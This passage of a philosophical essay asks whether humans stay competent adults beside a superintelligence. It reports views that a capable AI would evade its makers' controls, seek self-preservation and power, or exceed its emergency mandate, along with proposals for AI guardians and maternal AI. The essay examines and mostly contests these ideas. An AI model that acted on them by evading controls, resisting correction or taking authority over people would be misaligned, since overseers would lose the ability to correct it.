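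History is a poor guide to whether the sufficiency test or the comparative test is right. Roman women could run their own lives, and their guardians were not much better at it, so a fair judge would have freed them on either test. The colonial powers claimed a great superiority that they mostly didn't have. Nearly all such claims in history have been false, so we have almost no evidence about how competent adults would fare under a guardian who really was vastly abler.

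A judge with no stake in the result and a perfect measure of competence would have seen at once that Rush Roberts needed protection and that Aurelia Thaisous didn't need a guardian. But accurate measurement wouldn't settle how much ability is enough, or whether someone else's greater ability should matter. Gaius complained that the stated reason for guardianship was false. A perfectly honest machine that scored 10,000 could give the daughter a true reason, that it would decide far better than she would, but she would still have to ask whether that was the right kind of reason.

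Such a judge might also make mistakes, and the people under it might be unable to find them. The three Coeur d'Alene exposed the government's error by refusing to pay tax and going to court, and former colonies sponsored the resolution of 1960. Both groups understood the rules that had bound them well enough to show what was wrong with those rules. People under a far abler guardian might not, and if their minority never ended, none of them would ever look back on it from outside.

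## Whether humans remain adults beside a superintelligence

Every example so far has assumed that the superintelligence scores 10,000, that no human scores above 100, and that the gap never closes. If people could catch up, or if the superintelligence's much greater ability brought little benefit, they would not have to remain minors permanently, even under the comparative test.

### Whether people could catch up

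Geoffrey Hinton is a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. At a festival in Tenerife, he predicted that humans will fail to understand some of what AI tells them, as rats fail to understand prime numbers (ABC Color, *Hinton, padre de la IA*, 2026). He also said that systems far better than people at practically every intellectual task would very probably appear within ten years (Magdaleno, *KI als Mutter*, 2026).

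In a November 2026 report on the Chinese news site ifeng, Hinton expects AI to develop a branch of mathematics that humans can't understand, probably within ten years. He is predicting more than a difference in speed. A slow student can often follow a quick one's proof if she has enough time, but a rat can't learn about primes however long it takes. Some mathematicians replied that people laid down the definitions and axioms of mathematics, so AI's results will always rest on human foundations. That may be true, but it doesn't mean that humans will be able to understand the results. People also wrote the rules of chess, and grandmasters still can't explain some of the moves that the best programs make.

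The philosophers Price and Vold give physical reasons to expect a large gap between humans and a superintelligence. A human brain works at biochemical speeds, runs on about as much power as a light bulb and has to fit through the birth canal. They think it may fall as far short of the physical limits of thought as the eye does of the Webb Space Telescope.

Enhancement might narrow the gap, but a genetic change made in an embryo takes about twenty years to produce a cleverer adult, and engineers can replace a machine much sooner. An implant that connected the brain to a computer would avoid the delay, though the computer would do most of the extra thinking. If the daughter scores 60 without her implant and 9,000 with it, she may be using a machine's ability rather than matching it with her own. If a superintelligence knew how to raise people to its own level and chose not to, it would be responsible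 for prolonging their minority.

Greater intelligence may also stop being useful at some point. No superintelligence could beat a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses. Suppose the daughter is choosing between two jobs, and in four cases out of ten the better job depends on unforeseeable luck. Even a perfect judge would pick the better job only 80% of the time, getting the other six cases right and guessing correctly in half of these four. If the mother manages 75%, a superintelligence can beat her by only five percentage points. But this limit applies only to choosing between the two jobs. A superintelligence might also find the daughter a third job she had never heard of, or cure an illness that limited her choices, and it is hard to see where improvements of that kind would stop.

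The gap is currently very uneven. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* A mathematician who had been working on the problem disputes the credit. The Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 160 years, was proved in November, also with AI.

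Machines have no such lead at forecasting world events. Metaculus, a forecasting site, sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won the latest round by 0.26 points per question, a lead that chance could easily explain. Four of the ten professionals also finished above every individual bot. But in the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by about 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, found much the same on its own benchmark, which compares AI with people who have exceptionally good records. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had written in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines*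 (2026), partly because AI had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics. (He works with a company that makes AI forecasters.)

The tie between machines and the best human forecasters may mean that machines are still improving and are now passing those humans, or that both are close to the limit of what anyone can predict. We can't tell which from the scores. Scott Alexander explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that forecasting ability has no absolute scale, since a perfect record on easy questions proves little. We can only measure whether one forecaster beats another. For the same reason, we can't tell from a forecasting score whether someone predicts well enough to run her own life.

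The daughter's decision about whether to leave college is more like forecasting an election than proving a theorem. A machine can attempt a proof thousands of times and check each attempt, but she will leave college at most a few times, and the result depends on other people and on luck. A superintelligence might therefore have a smaller advantage over her in this decision than over mathematicians in proving theorems. But she is not a professional forecaster, and a good bot could probably already predict better than she can whether her new employer will survive the year.

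A large and lasting gap in competence between humans and a superintelligence is likely but not certain, and it may be much wider in some areas than in others. How much the gap matters depends on what people are deciding.

### Running one's own life

On the sufficiency test, the daughter remains an adult beside a superintelligence as long as life beside it doesn't require more ability than she has. It might well require less than life does now, since a machine could read the lease, file the tax return and notice an illness years before she would. If it also made society much richer, her mistakes would do her less harm. Leaving college for a doubtful job is less risky if losing the job no longer means losing her home, and on the risk-relative view a less risky choice requires less competence.

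Other changes could push her below the threshold, as in Wikler's city, and the most worrying is more powerful persuasion. Hinton warned in a speech that AI systems might one day control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy (Egan, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, 2025). A person needs enough self-control to resist the salesmen she is likely to meet. If every swindler could use an AI persuader that scored 10,000, hardly anyone would have enough self-control.

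However, the law also helps a mother protect her small child, by forbidding strangers to lure the child away with sweets. Adults could likewise forbid companies to aim superhuman persuasion at customers, or use a program to filter it out, and keep their authority over everything else. If the superintelligence itself were doing the persuading, making it their guardian would hardly protect them.

A superintelligence might also offer choices that no one has faced before, such as redesigning one's personality or moving one's mind into a computer. To consent, the daughter would have to understand what she would be like afterwards, and perhaps nobody can. On Bromwich and Millum's view, she would then lack competence for this one decision, as would everyone else, but remain competent for the rest. Even then, she doesn't obviously need a guardian. A decision about a gangrenous foot can't wait, because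 delay could kill the patient, but she can put off redesigning her personality until people understand it better.

Human competence looks sufficient for most decisions in life. The daughter can choose her friends, her religion, where to live and whether to have children with the abilities she has now, and none of these choices becomes harder because a machine can prove the Riemann hypothesis. The machine might predict which friends would make her happiest, and that would be worth hearing, but it doesn't show that she can't choose friends herself.

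### Whether competence that depends on an AI counts

Suppose life becomes harder and requires a score of 80. The daughter still scores 60 alone, but 90 when an AI explains things to her. Is she competent?

English law suggests that a person who needs help to understand a decision can still be competent to make it, since the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* counts what a person understands after a suitable explanation. Most people who live in cities would not last long without shops, doctors and written instructions, and nobody considers them less competent for it.

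How a person uses an AI's help can affect whether she stays competent. Two women might have the same AI adviser. One asks it why it recommends a job in another city, tells it that she would rather live near her sister than earn more, and turns down its first two plans. The other agrees to whatever it suggests. The first is using her own judgement with better information. The second may also be competent, since adults are free to follow advice blindly. But unused abilities tend to fade, and after thirty years of agreeing she might be unable to judge a plan even if she wanted to. She could then fall below the threshold of sufficient competence even though life had become no harder.

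Consulting several AIs could protect the daughter against a bad adviser. If three advisers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. If all three are copies of the same model and make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 90% of the time. Adding worse advisers doesn't help either. In the Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, while a team of the ten best bots nearly tied them. So she needs to know which advisers are good and whether they differ. She can learn some of this without following their reasoning, because organisations like Metaculus score predictions against what later happened.

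The stronger objection is that whoever supplies the AI could withdraw it and bring her back down to 60, which gives the supplier a good deal of power over her even if it never does so. But this objection concerns who controls the help, and a legal right to the help and a choice of several suppliers could reduce the danger. The worst arrangement would be for the machine that keeps her competent to become her guardian if she stopped being competent, since it could take charge of her just by explaining less.

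### Governing a society

Few people could set interest rates, so governments leave this to central banks. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that such delegation works only while the experts and the people who oversee them have roughly comparable minds. Legislators with a few economists on their staff can see whether inflation met its target, follow the bank governor's testimony and choose a different governor next time.

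Rost thinks that theories of legitimate government take this comparability for granted. Rawls wanted citizens to be able to assess the reasons given for political power. Philip Pettit, a political philosopher, holds that people are free only if nobody *could* interfere with them at will, so they need effective ways to contest their rulers' decisions. Rost reads Raz's theory as requiring that people be able to judge an authority's record. It is doubtful that citizens could do any of these things under a ruler whose mind is far beyond their own.

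To test the idea, Rost imagines a superintelligence with a limited job, such as monitoring threats to human survival or checking that countries keep to a treaty. A constitution confines it to that job, and human institutions keep all other powers. They can suspend or dissolve it, and its mandate lapses unless they renew it. Rost also assumes that it sincerely tries to do what it was created for. He then applies six requirements to it, trying each on an existing institution first.

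| Requirement | Question | Existing institution | Result for the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | An algorithm that advises American judges on sentencing | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Does it have to explain itself, and can anyone penalise it? | Central banks | Fails for now, though technical progress may help |
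| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | The dictators of the Roman republic | Unsolved, though technical progress may help |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower bodies can't? | National parliaments' right to object to EU laws | Fails, though better institutions may help |
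| Resilience | Can society cope if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, though better institutions may help |

Rost calls four of these failures structural because they would remain however engineers built the machine. They concern legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience. Having several superintelligences check one another might solve the resilience problem, and courts that enforced the limits of the mandate might solve the subsidiarity problem. He sees no institutional remedy for the other two, because nobody has worked out what it would mean to justify a decision to people who can't follow the reasons for it, or to contest a ruler that outperforms every critic.

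The legitimacy failure depends on a distinction between reasoning that people aren't shown and reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, although its maker kept its workings secret. The program is a simple statistical model, and anyone with some training could have understood it if the company had published it. Citizens might not understand a superintelligence's reasoning even if it published everything. Rost accepts that this failure would no longer be structural if better tools for interpreting AI made that reasoning accessible.

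He also argues that the failures would occur together. A central bank may be secretive and still have to answer to a committee that can replace its head, so one safeguard makes up for another. But citizens who don't understand the machine well enough can't assess its reasons, hold it to account or contest its decisions, so they lose all three protections.

A critic could say that Rost has fixed the result by taking his requirements from democratic theory. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed marks, so the requirements don't rule out everything. That shows the requirements distinguish between human institutions, but not that they are right for a ruler that isn't human. Rost grants that someone who judged governments purely by results might reach a more permissive conclusion. He thinks judging by results is the strongest defence of AI rule, but he doubts that citizens could check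 the results, because the machine might be the only one able to tell whether the statistics still measured what people cared about. This reply is good for subtle goals, such as a fair culture or a meaningful education, but weaker for famine or infant deaths, which people can count for themselves.

Rost's argument shows how running one's own life differs from overseeing a ruler. The ability the daughter needs to run her life doesn't depend on how clever her mother is, but the ability she needs to keep a ruler in check does depend on how clever the ruler is. Human adults could therefore be fully competent to run their own lives and still be unable to supervise a superintelligence. That would be a reason not to put one in charge. Similarly, a woman who couldn't tell whether a brilliant accountant was robbing her would be unwise to give him power over her savings, but that wouldn't mean she needed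 a guardian.

It is harder to say whether people govern their countries well enough. No one has set a threshold of competence for running a country, and history offers plenty of evidence on both sides. Greater ability also matters more in government than in private life, because bad government hurts people who never agreed to the risk. A child who goes hungry because of a foolish farm policy has a real complaint if her government could have had a much better policy.

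A government could often get a better policy from a superintelligent adviser. A parliament could ask the adviser what each farm policy would do, publish the answer and then vote. Voters would still have to decide how much they cared about cheap food, old villages or wild birds, because greater intelligence alone doesn't settle that. The court in *Loomis* drew a similar line by allowing a risk-assessment program to inform a sentence but not to determine it.

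Rost doubts that a superintelligence's role would remain advisory. The judge in a case like *Loomis* can form her own view of the defendant, but a minister who overruled a superintelligence would nearly always turn out to be wrong, and would soon stop overruling it. Legislators might also hand over powers by choice. Suppose a government has twenty departments, and each new parliament, pleased with the ones the machine already runs, transfers one more. With an election every five years, the machine would run all twenty after a century, and voters would have approved each transfer without ever voting for rule by a machine.

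This is a serious danger, but it comes from a series of human decisions, and people could decide differently. They could require a new vote to keep each transfer in force, or reserve some departments for humans, however much less efficient that is. Such rules would produce worse policy in some years, and citizens would have to think self-government was worth it. Rost notes that theorists of subsidiarity value self-government for its own sake, even when a higher authority would do better.

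### Whether a better conscience should be in charge

Price and Vold's argument about machine authority starts from a concern with safety. Engineers try to give powerful AI human values, but people treat one another and other animals badly by their own standards. A superintelligence that copied this conduct would amplify human faults. Price and Vold therefore argue that a superintelligence should be ethically as well as intellectually superhuman, and conclude that giving machines general intelligence will mean giving them moral authority too.

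Price and Vold see two problems with using a machine as a moral guide. The "getting started" problem is that people have to tell the machine what to look for, although they are confused about their own ideals and disagree with one another. The "destination" problem is that people who rely on such a guide may lose their autonomy. For example, a machine with higher standards might stop them from favouring their own group over strangers. Price and Vold ask whether anyone wants to live in "a well-curated moral zoo", even one whose fences the inhabitants never notice.

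Their argument gives a reason for a powerful machine to behave well, but not for it to make everyone else behave well. An honest accountant refuses to falsify a client's books, but he doesn't follow her home to see how she treats her children. This distinction would be harder to maintain if machines did nearly all the work in a society. A landlord who wanted to turn away foreigners might find that no machine would write the letter or change the locks, in which case the machines would be governing him just by refusing to help.

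Still, he would not be their ward. Price and Vold mention slavery, child labour and smoking in restaurants as freedoms that people were right to give up, all of which were freedoms to harm somebody else. Their present-day example is an AI that allocates a health service's resources more fairly than senior doctors do. The doctors would lose discretion over their patients' treatment, but not over their own lives. A superintelligence could stop much cruelty and unfairness on these grounds without any right to decide whether the daughter stays at college.

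### Dangers that leave no second chance

People learn to govern partly by making mistakes and correcting them, which they can't do after an engineered plague or a nuclear war that kills everyone. Price and Vold observe that humanity has survived the nuclear danger so far. But a level of care that seems ample from one year to the next may be far too low in the long run. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such a catastrophe is 1% a year. Humanity would then have a 99% chance of surviving any one year, but only about a 37% chance of surviving a century. If the yearly chance were 0.1%, the figure for the century would be about 90%.

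In this field human competence may well be insufficient, and increasingly so as technology puts greater destructive power into more hands. Advice is also least likely to be enough here. If an attack on the electricity grid or the release of a virus unfolds in minutes, a parliament that meets the following week can't respond in time, even with perfect advice. A superintelligence might need the authority to act first and explain later, much as a car's automatic emergency braking acts without waiting for the driver.

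Stopping someone from building a plague isn't paternalism in the usual sense, because a plague threatens everyone. It also doesn't depend on the daughter being incompetent. The machine could have the power to block orders for dangerous DNA without having any say in where she works.

It might be hard to keep the power that narrow. Rost expects that a superintelligence would be tempted to exceed its mandate in a crisis, and that people would be tempted to approve afterwards if the rescue succeeded. He adds that complicated problems have no clear boundaries, so a machine that could see how they connect would always have a reason to extend its reach. To catch one person with a home laboratory, it might watch everyone's home. The daughter could then lose most of her privacy without anyone having claimed to know what was good for her.

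The Romans limited emergency power by appointing a dictator for no more than six months, with orders to preserve the constitution. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost points out that a dictator was only somewhat more capable than other Romans, lived among them and had to fear the consequences of staying on. None of that would be true of a superintelligence, so its limits would have to be built in. Nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

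A superintelligence that would protect humans may also be the greatest danger to them. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Hinton as saying of AI in October 2026, "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance." He puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades at 10 to 20%. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, complains that this estimate has no basis in science, and it is certainly a personal judgement. The same month, Hinton joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack, a proposal that would have humans guarding the machines.

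Suppose humanity faces a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, and putting a superintelligence in charge of preventing catastrophe would remove that risk but carry a one-time 10% risk of disaster. Over a period longer than about eleven years, handing over control would be safer than never doing so. But each year of delay adds only about one percentage point of risk, so it would be better to wait whenever another year of safety research could be expected to lower the 10% by more than that. Even someone convinced that humanity can't protect itself for ever therefore has a good reason not to hurry.

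### Hinton's mothers and babies

Hinton comes closer to accepting that humans will be minors than anyone in Rost's or Price and Vold's discussion. Egan reports that at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton said companies would fail to keep AI submissive because it would be much cleverer than they were and would find ways around their controls. He expects any capable AI agent to try to stay alive and gain more control. He therefore thinks its makers should give it something like maternal instincts, so that it cares about people even when it no longer has to obey them. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he said (Fortune, 2025). A baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

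He admits he doesn't know how to build such instincts, but in TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans*, he argues that they would at least be stable. An AI that can rewrite its own code could delete its concern for people but wouldn't want to, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their instincts because they know doing so would be bad for the baby. He thinks only other advanced AIs could restrain an AI that turned against people.

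A baby has limited control over its mother. By crying, it can get her out of bed at three in the morning, but she decides what it eats and which doctor it sees. Hinton seems to accept this. TechCentral.ie reports that he wants a mother and not an assistant because people can dismiss an assistant, but "you can't fire your mother". Its columnist objects that the comparison is sexist, since it assumes that caring and self-sacrifice are women's work. Hinton could answer that objection by talking about devoted parents of either sex, but he would still have left out that children grow up. A grown daughter can't fire her mother, but she has a legal right to ignore her advice and move to another city.

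Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, told the same conference that Hinton had framed the problem wrongly. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said that nobody should be asked, or should choose, to give up their dignity. Emmett Shear, who was briefly head of OpenAI, wanted people and AI systems to form collaborative relationships. Neither Li nor Shear addresses Hinton's fear that a superintelligence will do as it likes whatever people think about their dignity. Hinton's proposal is about how humans could survive beside something they can't control, so it doesn't address Li's concern about what kind of life they would have if they did survive.

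Both could have what they want if the machine felt about people as a good mother feels about a *grown* child. A wise mother of an eighteen-year-old still has her maternal instincts. She worries, offers money and advice, and would run into the road to save her daughter from a car, but she doesn't claim the right to choose her daughter's job. Concern for someone's good can motivate help, but it doesn't settle who has authority over that person.

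Hinton's later remarks could support either a mother who lets go of her children or one who looks after them for life. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* quotes a slide from a 2026 talk in which he has the AI wanting humans "to realize their full but rather limited potential". Running one's own life is surely a large part of human potential, so a mother who wanted people to realise it would have to let go of them. He also told TMTPost that mothers want the best even for a disabled child who will never be as clever as they are. That comparison could suggest lifelong care, but an eighteen-year-old who will never be as clever as her mother doesn't need such care for that reason alone.

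In October 2026 Hinton was still promoting the idea in Tenerife, where, as Magdaleno describes it, the mother looks after a helpless baby. Humans might be helpless against a hostile superintelligence, but a baby is also helpless because it can't feed itself or decide anything. A small country beside a powerful neighbour may be unable to defend itself, but it can still run its own affairs. It needs treaties, allies and a neighbour with decent intentions, and it would be strange to offer it a governor instead. Hinton gives strong reasons to think that people will be vulnerable to superintelligent machines, but that doesn't make them incompetent.

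Some writers have accepted guardianship more openly. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that humanity might build an "AI Nanny", somewhat more intelligent than people, to watch over the world and hold back dangerous technologies until someone understood them better. He wanted it to give up control within two hundred years, which sounds like the long apprenticeship that Franklin-Hall imagined for Methuselahs. But the Nanny was to hand over control to a more intelligent AI, so people might remain minors even after its term ended.

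Others expect a superintelligence to take control whatever anyone does, and conclude that the only good future is one in which it rules on humanity's behalf. They often describe such rule using an idea that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed in 2004. The machine would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. This avoids tying the future to any present-day doctrine and would let the machine correct its view of what people want as it learned more.

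People seem to very much want to control their own future, and it isn't clear that they would want this less if they were wiser. A superintelligence that worked out their wishes correctly might find that they wanted it to prevent extinction, give advice when asked and otherwise leave them alone. Or it might find that on reflection they would prefer a guardian. They couldn't check that finding if they couldn't follow the reasoning, and a machine seeking power would report the same thing. The superintelligence could ask people whether they want a guardian, but then it would have to accept a refusal.
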